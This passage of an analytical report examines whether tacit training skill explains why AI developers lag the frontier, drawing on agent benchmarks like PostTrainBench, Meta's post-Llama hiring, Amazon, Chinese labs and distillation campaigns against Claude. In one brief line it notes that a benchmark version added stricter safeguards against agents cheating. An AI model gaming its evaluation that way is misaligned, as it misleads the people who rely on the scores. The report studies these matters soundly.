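|---|---|
| None | under 20% |
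| Short paper | 12–25% |
| Description | 16–26% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% |
| All three | 24–46% |

The form of the document mattered more than its length. Pseudocode was about twice as useful as a paper, the form companies usually publish in. Adding the other documents to the pseudocode often made the result worse. DeepSeek's R1, by contrast, did poorly with most of the documents on their own and better with all three together.

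Even with every document, o3-mini recovered less than half of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues had checked and corrected the descriptions, so secrecy can't explain much of the shortfall. The agent lacked the ability to turn a description into fast, working code. For a human team, this would include general programming ability and tacit training skill, which the experiment doesn't separate.

The agents also did much worse on a sequence of steps than on a single one. On the second step, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the improvement when it started from the volunteers' code but only about 20% when it started from its own code. By the third step it recovered nothing. A real recipe contains dozens of steps that depend on each other, so small misunderstandings could accumulate in the same way for people.

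These models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than current agents, so the percentages are out of date. The design is still useful because researchers can run the same model twice with different documents, whereas they can never find two human teams with identical ability. Its main weakness is that the model's training data may have included descriptions of the records.

In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents one of four base models, one chip and ten hours, but no recipe, and asked them to improve the model's score on one of seven tests. The best agent in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the developers' own finished versions 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap.

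Later agents do much better. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 33.8% for Opus 4.8 on a version of the benchmark with stricter safeguards against cheating, which is 60% of the difference. The comparison is uneven because the developers used far more compute and wanted models that were good at everything, while the agent had to do well on only one test at a time. In one case, an agent tuned a Google model to 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

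One of the four base models is Hugging Face's SmolLM3, whose developers documented their work in much more detail than Google or Alibaba did for the other three. If such documentation helps, agents should come closer to the official result for SmolLM3, and the scores that Gao and colleagues report fit this. Their best agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, recovered 90% of the difference for SmolLM3, 72% for Google's Gemma, and 65% and 43% for Alibaba's two Qwen models. Most of the other strong agents also did best on SmolLM3, though usually by a smaller margin. But Hugging Face's finished version has the lowest average score of the four, so it may have been easier to match.

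### Learning from instructions and from examples

The main experiment by Gao and colleagues comes closer to testing the difference between reading about a skill and seeing someone practise it. They recorded stronger AI agents post-training models on a wide range of tasks and kept 324 sessions that showed good working habits and improved the result. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on these records. The larger model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. It completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 settings before the fine-tuning and in all 28 afterwards.

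Both versions had the same written instructions and workflow during the test, so the examples added something the instructions hadn't. The quality of the examples also mattered. On a smaller version of the benchmark, a model trained on sessions selected only for success scored 26, one trained on sessions selected only for good habits scored 31, and one trained on sessions selected for both scored 53.

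The researchers also tested more specific written advice, this time on the stronger agents, in 100 sessions with it and 100 without. Without the advice, 22 sessions used too little training data and 23 produced a model that didn't stop writing when it should have. With the advice, the first number fell to three, but the second fell only to 14.

The improvement from examples cannot all be attributed to tacit knowledge. Gao and colleagues can describe much of what the fine-tuned model learned, such as which datasets to choose and how to set the marker that ends an answer. Learning from a stronger model may also have raised the model's general ability. In the final test, the researchers did not try the original small model with the specific advice added. If that advice had also raised the score to 30%, a better manual could have taught everything the examples did.

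### Missing failures and small runs

Published reproductions make reproducing a result look faster than it is, because teams that fail seldom write a paper about it. We know about ByteDance's disappointing first run only because a better one followed. Surveys soon after a release make the bias worse. Suppose reproducing a result takes 12 months on average, with a constant chance of success each month. After 100 days, only 24% of teams would have finished, and those teams would have taken 1.6 months on average. A survey of finished projects at that point would underestimate the true average by a factor of more than seven.

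A register of attempts would largely solve this problem. Teams would announce their target, compute and starting date before the first run, so researchers could count unfinished attempts as well as successes.

The other serious weakness is that the models are small. The speedrunning model has 124 million parameters, PostTrainBench uses models of up to four billion, and ByteDance's has 32 billion. Frontier runs are far larger, so these reproductions could miss the skill whose absence delays a follower most. Meta's restarts suggest that large runs need a lot of practical attention, but many followed hardware failures, which more or better chips might have prevented.

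These attempts are also biased in the opposite direction, because many people who try to reproduce a result are academics or volunteers with little compute and no commercial reason to finish. Their delays are weak evidence of how long a well-funded company would take if catching up were its main goal.

### A better experiment

A direct test would give the same task to teams of similar ability and vary only what they can learn from the original developers. The task could be the one ByteDance attempted, which was to reach a target score starting from a fixed open model and using a fixed set of questions. Every team would have the same chips, and an organiser would randomly assign the teams to four groups.

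- The first group gets the published paper.
- The second also gets the code, the settings and complete logs, including those of failed runs.
- The third gets all of these documents and transcripts of the advice that a member of the original team gave to other teams.
- The fourth gets the documents and regular meetings with that adviser, who can look at the team's own runs.

The difference between the first two groups would measure the effect of what the developers had recorded but left out of the paper. The transcripts would add what the adviser could explain when asked. Any further advantage in the fourth group would come from having an experienced person look at the team's particular problem, which is much closer to tacit skill as Polanyi and Collins understood it. The other three groups should each have an equally able adviser who has never worked on such a run, because otherwise the fourth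 group would also benefit from an extra researcher.

Even the fourth group might be slower than the original developers. To measure that remaining difference, the organiser could ask the developers to repeat the task on another model, with the same chips and new questions.

The number of teams depends on how much their times vary. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a difference between two groups with reasonable confidence takes this many teams in each:

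*teams per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²*

If completion times have a standard deviation of four weeks and an adviser saves four weeks, each group needs 16 teams, or 64 in all. If the adviser saves only two weeks, the total rises to 256. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. One such run for each of 64 teams would cost about $19 million, and most teams would need more than one. A task on the scale of ByteDance's would probably be cheaper. AI agents could do a small version for much less, since Rank and colleagues put the chip cost of one ten-hour attempt at up to $30.

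Nobody could run this experiment with 64 teams at the frontier, where one training run can occupy a large share of a company's chips. The nearest substitute is to study a company that already has the chips and then hires people who know how to use them.

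## Companies with ample chips, before and after hiring experienced staff

If a developer has as many chips as the leader and still trails, chips can't explain its lag. The compute gap in the lag formula is then 1, so on a frontier that grows tenfold a year, a six-month lag implies a skill deficit of at least 3.2, and a larger one if the follower also gained from copying. That deficit includes data, talent and secrets as well as practical skill. If the company then hires people who have run large training jobs elsewhere, changes nothing else, and catches up, those people must have brought something it lacked, whether practical skill, general ability or knowledge of a rival's methods.

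Meta comes closest to having tried this, although it changed almost everything else at the same time.

### Meta and the failure of Llama 4

Meta had plenty of chips. In January 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. It also had experience. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says two of Meta's Llama 3 models were the best open models in the world on release, but calls the next generation, Llama 4, "disastrous". When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a specially tuned version came second in LM Arena's rankings, but the version people could download ranked far lower. Meta postponed the largest Llama 4 model.

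A shortage of chips is therefore an unlikely explanation, and so is a simple lack of practice, because Meta had trained Llama 3 only a year earlier. In Shao's interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert, the researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, blames internal politics. He says vice-presidents competed for influence by showing that their own contributions raised benchmark scores, and that the combined model suffered. If he is right, Meta had skilled people but wasted their skill, and new managers might have helped as much as new engineers.

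Meta's training teams may also have had fewer chips than their rivals in 2025, since the company uses many of its chips to recommend posts and target advertisements. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI computing power than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Counting only the data centres they can link to Meta's new AI lab, they estimate that the lab's training compute will be comparable to that of the two leaders in 2026 and 2027. The assumption that Meta has as many chips as its rivals therefore fits the period after the hiring better than the period before it.

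### The hiring and the first Muse models

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, a company that sells training data. Kan and colleagues think the real purpose was to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of its best staff. By the end of that month, Meta had reportedly recruited at least 14 researchers for what became Meta Superintelligence Labs, most of them from OpenAI and a few from Anthropic and Google. Some pay packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few were worth over a billion. Later recruits included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung from OpenAI and several founding members of the start-up Thinking Machines.

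The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It came fourth on Artificial Analysis's index, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Kan and colleagues found that it trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open models released around the same time, on most benchmarks, so Meta had arguably lost ground to its rivals since Llama 3. In July they tried an update, Muse Spark 1.1, and judged it roughly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier.

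Meta's position then improved quickly. Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's fourth release in five months, scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2 September 2026). *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) covered the next family, Muse Wonder, on 12 October. The larger version, Muse Wonder Full, scored 56 on the index, two points below Opus 5.5 and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). Artificial Analysis revised the index in September, so the fall from 62 to 56 doesn't mean that Meta's models got worse.

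Meta's result looks weaker on version 5 of the index, which relies more on hidden questions. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence* (2026) gives the standard Muse Wonder 44 points, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. That score is for the model Meta sells to developers, not for Muse Wonder Full, which comes only with a subscription to Meta's coding tool. In the autumn of 2026 Meta was between two and 14 points behind Anthropic, depending on the version of Muse Wonder and the index used, but by either measure it had improved a lot in 18 months.

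### How much of Meta's efficiency gain was catching up

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives a figure that bears more directly on skill. It reports that the company rebuilt its pretraining methods over nine months and can now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta got this figure by training a series of small models with the new methods, fitting a curve to the results and comparing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

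Some of that gain would have come anyway. Muse Spark came out a year after Maverick, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency across the field improves twofold to sixfold a year. A company that kept pace with the field would have needed two to six times less compute by April 2026. Dividing the tenfold gain by those figures leaves a 1.7-fold to fivefold gain relative to the field, or about three to eight months of progress on a frontier that grows tenfold a year.

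Three to eight months is a substantial part of any published lag, so the change at Meta clearly mattered. But the figure is Meta's own, and it combines improvements in architecture, optimisation and data selection. The new staff may have worked out those improvements themselves, copied them from open models or remembered them from previous employers, so the estimate could include a good deal that isn't tacit skill. It also relies on a curve fitted to small models, which can't show how well a team handles a very large run, one of the tasks for which tacit skill is most useful.

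### What else changed at Meta

Meta's training data changed almost as much as its staff. The company worked with over 1,000 physicians on training data for health questions. In late May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to work full-time on tasks and practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it began recording employees' screens to make the tasks realistic. For comparison, Kan and colleagues calculate that experts on the platform of Mercor, a leading supplier of such data, worked the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time jobs in the second quarter of 2026.

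The dates help a little in separating the effect of the staff Meta hired in June 2025 from that of the new data operation. The 3,000 engineers started after Muse Spark came out in April, so they can't have contributed to that model, but they may well have contributed to the much better results in September and October. The June 2025 hires were there for both. If Muse Spark is the best evidence of what those hires achieved without the data operation, the evidence is modest, since the model was only about as good as those of much poorer Chinese companies.

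Chips, leadership and priorities changed too. Meta is building five data-centre campuses of at least a gigawatt each, and it hired three members of OpenAI's computing team to help. It also stopped publishing its best models, so it no longer had to make them easy for outsiders to run. Fortune (2026) reported that a separate Meta unit was working alongside Wang's on what an internal memo called a "data engine", a move that many people saw as Zuckerberg hedging his bets.

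Distillation is harder to assess because Meta disclosed neither Muse Spark's training data nor its methods. But Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the new team was training on outputs from open models by Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Any developer can use these models, so they can't explain why Meta improved faster than others unless the old Llama team had used them less.

The timing of the hiring also makes its effect hard to measure. Meta recruited because Llama 4 had gone unusually badly, so its next model would probably have been better anyway. Economists see the same problem with job-training schemes. People often enrol just after a temporary fall in earnings, so their pay recovers and the scheme seems to work even if it taught them nothing. If Meta was normally six months behind and Llama 4 left it 12 months behind, the old team could have halved the gap with a competent next model,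 which is plausible given Llama 3's success.

### xAI, Amazon and Thinking Machines

Elon Musk's xAI had both chips and experienced people almost from the start. Musk announced the company in July 2023 with about a dozen founding researchers, many of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, and in 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 chips in a few months. In February 2025, 19 months after the announcement, its model Grok 3 took first place on LM Arena. A new company with both chips and experienced staff can get close to the frontier in under two years. Because xAI acquired the two together, its rise doesn't show how far it would have got with only one.

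xAI's later history is more useful evidence. At least half of its founders had left by February 2026, but it kept its chips. It has since become SpaceXAI, and Kan and colleagues report that it rents $26 billion of computing capacity a year to Anthropic and Google. Lambert told Shao that xAI "barely exists now". A company that rents out that much capacity evidently isn't short of chips, and the loss of its founders could explain why it couldn't use them better itself. It could also have decided that renting out chips was a safer source of income than competing, and it went through a merger in the same period.

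Amazon plans $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, among the highest totals in the industry, according to *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026). Amazon's main role in AI has been to host other companies, including Anthropic, so this total doesn't show how many chips Amazon's own researchers could use and can easily lead to an overestimate.

Amazon did hire experienced people. In late 2024 it set up an AGI Lab in San Francisco under David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI and co-founded Adept. According to PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon*, the head of the wider AI programme left at the end of 2025, Luan left in February 2026, and Amazon closed the lab in July. A month before the closure, Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge, conceded that Amazon's models were not at the frontier on the largest and hardest tasks, as 茄子 (2026) reported in *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员*.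 The job cuts included post-training staff.

Amazon's results then improved while it was losing staff. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported that Amazon had stopped developing most of its models and was moving resources to one new effort under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined when it acquired the robotics start-up Covariant in 2024. On 1 December the new group released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, called it the best American open-weight model in some time and put it six months behind the closed frontier, whereas earlier American open models had been eight or nine months behind. Lambert counted from GPT-5.5, which the US government was already testing in April, so a lag of about seven months may be more accurate.

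The reports on Amazon describe a new leader and a narrower focus before Ergo, but no wave of experienced recruits. An Amazon spokesperson said the company was "sharpening our focus" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). If focus was enough, Amazon already had the skill but was spreading it across too many products. Other explanations are possible. Ergo has what Lambert calls a fairly standard architecture, so by late 2026 its engineers could build on many published designs, and Abbeel's group may have started well before July.

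How well Ergo did also depends on who tested it. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65.4 on the company's own unpublished set of software tasks, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6 but well behind Opus 5.5 at 85.3. On Artificial Analysis's index, Ergo scores 38 and Kimi 47. Gupta, in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, quotes DeSantis as saying that Ergo is "not quite as good" as the latest closed models.

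Thinking Machines is nearly the opposite of Amazon, with veteran staff and far less money. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and recruited many former colleagues. Its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026 with one trillion parameters. Lambert's *Open models recap* called its scores decent but not at the frontier. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, was the leading American open model until Amazon's Ergo. Ergo scores 1,108 on a public ranking of agent tasks, only four points ahead of Inkling 2 Small, which is still better at general conversation, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

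A start-up full of experienced people thus came close to a company with far more money, which suggests that experience can make up for some missing resources. But both were well behind Moonshot, another company with limited chips, whose engineers mostly didn't come from OpenAI. Experience at a leading American company is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for building a strong model. Thinking Machines also lost several founding members to Meta while it was building its models.

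### Developers that caught up with few chips

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Lambert's remark from November 2025 that some Chinese companies with highly rated models had started work on them only after DeepSeek's success. Lambert added that many Chinese companies took "only 6 months" to come roughly level with the open frontier. If tacit skill were slow to acquire, companies that started late with few experienced staff should have needed years to catch up.

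Those six months had to cover hiring, collecting data, building software and training, so learning the practical skill can't have taken longer. But the companies were trying to match the best open models, which Epoch AI estimated were then three months behind the best closed ones. DeepSeek and others had also published much of what a newcomer needed to know, and a company starting in 2022 would have had much less published work to learn from. Lambert counts only companies that succeeded, and some of them belonged to large internet groups that already employed many machine-learning engineers. With a good training recipe and capable engineers, six months may be enough to learn what a strong follower needs to know.

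The time a company needs to learn also differs from the lag that missing skill causes. A newcomer might reach the leader's present standard in six months, but the leader would have learned six months' worth of new things in the meantime. Fast starts therefore show that followers can learn quickly, not that they lose nothing by learning later.

DeepSeek's staff are further evidence that a company can develop the skill itself. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Most of the team therefore can't have learned large-scale training inside OpenAI or Google. They could have learned it at DeepSeek, which has a reputation for thrift but had ample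 chips to practise on, because its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the US restricted exports in 2022.

Lambert's visits to Chinese companies in the spring of 2026 suggest how people acquire training skill. Many of the researchers were students or in their mid-twenties, in organisations of at most a few hundred people. Lambert told Shao that language models are so complex that researchers must absorb an enormous amount of context to work out what is holding a model back, and that young people with few other commitments have the time and attention to do so. Some very successful academics never adapt, because they look for abstract explanations when the model needs a practical fix. This is only one observer's impression, but it distinguishes talent from training skill more clearly than most of the company cases do, because it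 suggests that strong academic researchers may lack the skill and that a capable student may pick it up within a year or two of full-time work.

There are several other explanations for how followers with few chips keep up. Lambert and co-host Florian Brand list some in *Open models recap*:

- Chinese companies had far more chips by mid-2026 than for their previous models, partly through smuggling and data centres abroad.
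- They have fewer customers, so they can use more of their chips for training.
- They had begun to buy training data from outside suppliers.
- Following is cheaper than leading, as an engineer at Moonshot pointed out to Lambert.

Distillation belongs on the list too, although China's foreign ministry called the US agencies' accusations groundless. Osmonbekov also quotes an analyst, Brendan Burke, who credits Chinese engineers with making attention, the part of a model that relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times more efficient. Burke thinks they found the method because they were short of chips. If so, they learned something from the shortage that richer companies were slower to learn, and comparing them with those companies could show a negative skill deficit.

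### Whether talent is the scarce input

Dylan Patel, the chief executive of SemiAnalysis, thinks a lack of talent, not money, holds most followers back. Asked why nobody had spent a few billion dollars on an American open model better than Kimi or DeepSeek, Patel answered, "It's not money, it's talent". Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, quotes the exchange and agrees. Patel argues that the most talented people work mainly at Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta's new lab, while the rest are scattered across a hundred start-ups. Patel thinks Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as those of the American leaders and lack only compute and a large business.

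Patel's account implies that Moonshot lags almost entirely because it has too few chips, rather than too little skill, while an American start-up that could raise enough money would still trail because it lacked people. The average share of lag due to skill across all followers would then describe neither company.

Some of Patel's examples fit the argument poorly, however. Patel lists DeepMind and Meta among the places where the most talented people work, but also names them, along with xAI, as companies that have outspent Chinese developers and still regularly fallen behind them. Talent and money together were apparently not enough at those companies, and Lambert says that an organisation with billions of dollars and solid people "may not get you there". The companies may have lacked focus or good management, as Lambert believes Meta did in 2025.

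Dylan Patel doesn't treat chips as plentiful either. In *Dylan Patel*, an August interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the two discussed how OpenAI and Anthropic could control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from each chip and can outbid everyone else. Kan and colleagues, including Dylan Patel, list data, talent and compute as the three requirements for a frontier model. The quotation about talent is best read as a claim that money can't quickly buy the people, but it doesn't show how much of their value comes from tacit knowledge.

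Even if Patel is right that people are the scarce input, hiring from a leading company changes several things at once. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta brings general ability, experience with large training runs and knowledge of what OpenAI tried and rejected. The move may also attract other good researchers, and an executive who has just agreed to a nine-figure pay package is likely to provide the chips the researcher needs. If the company then improves, that result would fit both Patel's theory that talent is scarce and the theory that tacit skill is scarce.

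A prominent hire doesn't always produce an obvious improvement, either. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent in December 2025. The following July, Lambert and Brand listed seven or eight leading Chinese developers on a podcast and didn't include Tencent, though Lambert said they might have forgotten some. The omission is weak evidence that nothing improved, and seven months is a short time to rebuild a training programme. Tencent had also reorganised its AI departments when it appointed Yao, so even a large improvement would be hard to credit to one person. A proper check would compare Tencent's models from before and after the appointment on the same version of a benchmark.

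### An event study of staff moves

Economists often study dated changes like these with an event study. They line up many cases by the month of the change, track the outcome before and after, and compare it with similar cases without the change. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang did this in *Superstar Extinction* (2010) for 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly early. Their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down. Such deaths are useful because they are unrelated to how well the co-authors' research was going.

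For AI developers, the event would be the arrival of a group of researchers, and the outcome would be the company's lag on a fixed set of private tests. To separate experience from talent, a researcher would compare companies that hired people who had worked on large training runs with companies that hired equally accomplished people who hadn't. Publication records and previous pay could roughly measure general ability. A third group of companies that hired nobody unusual would show how lags were changing without such hires. The results in the table are invented.

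| New staff | Lag when they arrived | Lag a year later | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong researchers with large-run experience | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Equally strong researchers without it | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| No unusual hiring | 8 months | 7 months | 1 month |

In this example, one month of the improvement would have happened anyway, one month came from adding able people and two came from their experience. The calculation assumes that all three groups were on similar paths before the hiring, which a researcher can check by looking at the preceding year. If the first group was already catching up faster, or had just suffered a failure like Llama 4, the comparison would be unfair. The researcher would also have to match companies on chips and data, and record any large purchases of either during the year.

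The timing of an improvement also helps show whether new hires caused it. Meta took about nine months to rebuild its pretraining methods and release a first model, so an improvement within weeks of a hire probably comes from work already under way. But if the study runs for several years, the effect of the original hires will be mixed with the effects of the chips, data and further recruits they helped to attract.

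Even then, the two months would partly reflect secrets, because experienced recruits know their former employer's methods. Secrets lose value as the field advances, while practical judgement probably lasts longer. A researcher could therefore compare recruits who came directly from a leading company with recruits who had spent a year away from frontier work, for instance because of a noncompete contract. Both groups would have similar experience, but the second would know less about current methods. If both helped their new employers equally, recent secrets would not be the main reason the recruits were useful.

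The best events to study would be moves that had little to do with the new employer's prospects. Amazon's closure of its AGI Lab is a possible source, since it put experienced people on the job market at a time other companies hadn't chosen. The timing of their moves would be partly accidental, although they could still choose where to go and the strongest companies may have hired the best of them. Staff moves are also fairly easy to observe. Author lists on technical papers show who worked on which model, as the Hoover study of DeepSeek demonstrated, and professional profiles give dates.

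The number of companies is a more serious obstacle. Suppose yearly changes in lag have a standard deviation of three months, and experience reduces lag by two months. By the rule of thumb used for reproduction experiments, each of the two hiring groups would need 36 events, or 72 in all, but only a few dozen companies train large models. Researchers could get more evidence from each company by measuring abilities separately. If a company hires a team that has run large-scale reinforcement learning for coding, its coding scores should improve more than its scores in areas where the team doesn't work. Both sets of scores would come from a company with the same overall management and chip supply, although the company might give the new team more than its share of the chips.

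## What happens when access to model outputs or chips is cut

Besides studying what happens when a company hires experienced people, researchers can study what happens when it loses something that may have been making up for a lack of skill. If a follower has been training on a rival's model outputs and the rival cuts off access, the follower has to replace what those outputs contributed with its own work. Its lag over the next year or so should show how well it manages. Losing access to chips is a similar test. Either event is a natural experiment if it comes from outside the company and changes one cause of the lag while leaving the others roughly as they were.

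Chinese developers' access to model outputs or chips has been interrupted several times since 2022. None of these interruptions was a clean test of what losing access does, and two of the most important came a day apart in November 2026.

### How much followers took from Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) are much larger. Between May and July, operators linked to Alibaba had 151 million exchanges and Moonshot had 23 million, while DeepSeek had 12.1 million in 14 days of July, for a total of more than 186 million.

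In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. On that assumption, MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens by February, and the September figures come to between 1.9 trillion and 4.7 trillion. For comparison, Ai2's fine-tuning data for its open model Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens. Lambert's view that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference to its next model was reasonable in February, but by July DeepSeek was averaging more than five times that many exchanges every day.

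Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models', and kept at least some of those answers for training. Alibaba also used Claude as an engineering assistant. But Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected on its own models.

The evidence of distillation comes almost entirely from the American companies. China's Commerce Ministry said the US government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). None of the three companies accused in February had responded when the news site TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba hadn't responded either when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported a similar accusation in June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack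 substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". OpenAI has also linked part of a campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but it offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

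### What a stronger model's answers are worth

In the best-documented case of distillation, DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 worked solutions from its R1 model. DeepSeek published the results, and Epoch AI collected them. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
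|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek and ByteDance both applied reinforcement learning to the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 47% and 50% on AIME. Training that model to imitate R1 brought it to 72.6% with no reinforcement learning of its own. A team that had never run reinforcement learning could therefore have beaten two experienced teams by copying R1. Distillation can hide a lack of training skill, but it also hides a lack of chips, because R1 has far more total parameters and its answers depend on all the compute DeepSeek spent on it.

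The savings in the table vary too much between tests to give a single efficiency factor. Epoch AI estimates that matching the distilled models' scores without distillation would take several times more pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. It guesses that distillation gives a severalfold gain across a broad range of abilities, partly because OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they come from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller models do noticeably worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

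Lambert thinks the gain from distillation is shrinking. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert explains that followers mainly use a stronger model's answers for fine-tuning, to give a new model good reasoning habits at the start. A typical set has about a million prompts. This helps most when a company moves into an unfamiliar subject, such as research physics. Matching the performance of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 then still takes "A TON of work", including more data generation, filtering and a great deal of reinforcement learning.

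A follower can't use a stronger model's outputs in place of its own reinforcement learning, because the method strengthens the successful attempts of the model being trained. Nathan Lambert notes in Interconnects that generating those attempts accounts for most of the cost. A follower can still use the stronger model to grade them. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude for this, but Lambert doubts that it helped much.

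Distillation also takes skill. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and Lambert says that researchers building open training recipes have struggled to use the newest models as teachers. Sometimes a teacher's answers make the student worse for no obvious reason. A company that is good at choosing teachers and filtering their answers gets more out of the same access, so it stands to lose more when that access is cut. If its lag then grows, the reason may be that its engineers put their effort into a skill they can no longer use.

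### Buying data and practice environments

A company that loses access to a rival's model outputs can pay people to produce some of the training material it needs. The scarcest material is good problems paired with environments, which are simulated software, websites or workplaces where a model can practise and a program can check the result. American developers buy these from suppliers such as Scale AI and Mechanize. The equivalent Chinese industry is relatively underdeveloped, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS infers that Chinese developers may rely on distillation because they can't buy enough expert data at home.

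This makes purchased data a seventh thing to track, or at least a part of the data category that can change quickly. Suppose a company loses access to Claude, spends $200 million on experts and environments, and stays seven months behind. Its lag would be unchanged because $200 million was enough to replace distillation and somebody at the company knew what to buy, not because distillation had been worthless.

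The two sources of data also overlap. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers bought transcripts of other people's conversations with American models from the resellers that sold access to those models. Alibaba used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments. Blocking access to Claude therefore also makes some purchased data scarcer and slows work on environments that a company might have used instead.

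### The gap in chips, and how a shortage spreads

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The companies Denain and Wu examined used most of their research computing for work other than final training runs.

That division affects when the loss of chips would show up in a company's models. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 20 for its final run and 80 for everything else. If it loses 30 units, it can leave the final run alone and cut the rest from 80 to 50. Its next model might be almost as good as planned, because most of the experiments behind it are finished. The model after that would come from a team that had tested fewer ideas and had less practice. A researcher who looked only at the next release could therefore underestimate the effect of losing the chips.

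US controls on advanced chips have also never been a sudden cut. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, has expanded them intermittently since October 2022. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed licences for restricted chips even outside the country. Quartz (2026) reported that BIS had to clarify this in May 2026, amid questions about whether these companies' overseas subsidiaries had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Between those dates, BIS loosened a different part of the rules. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that from January 2026 BIS would consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

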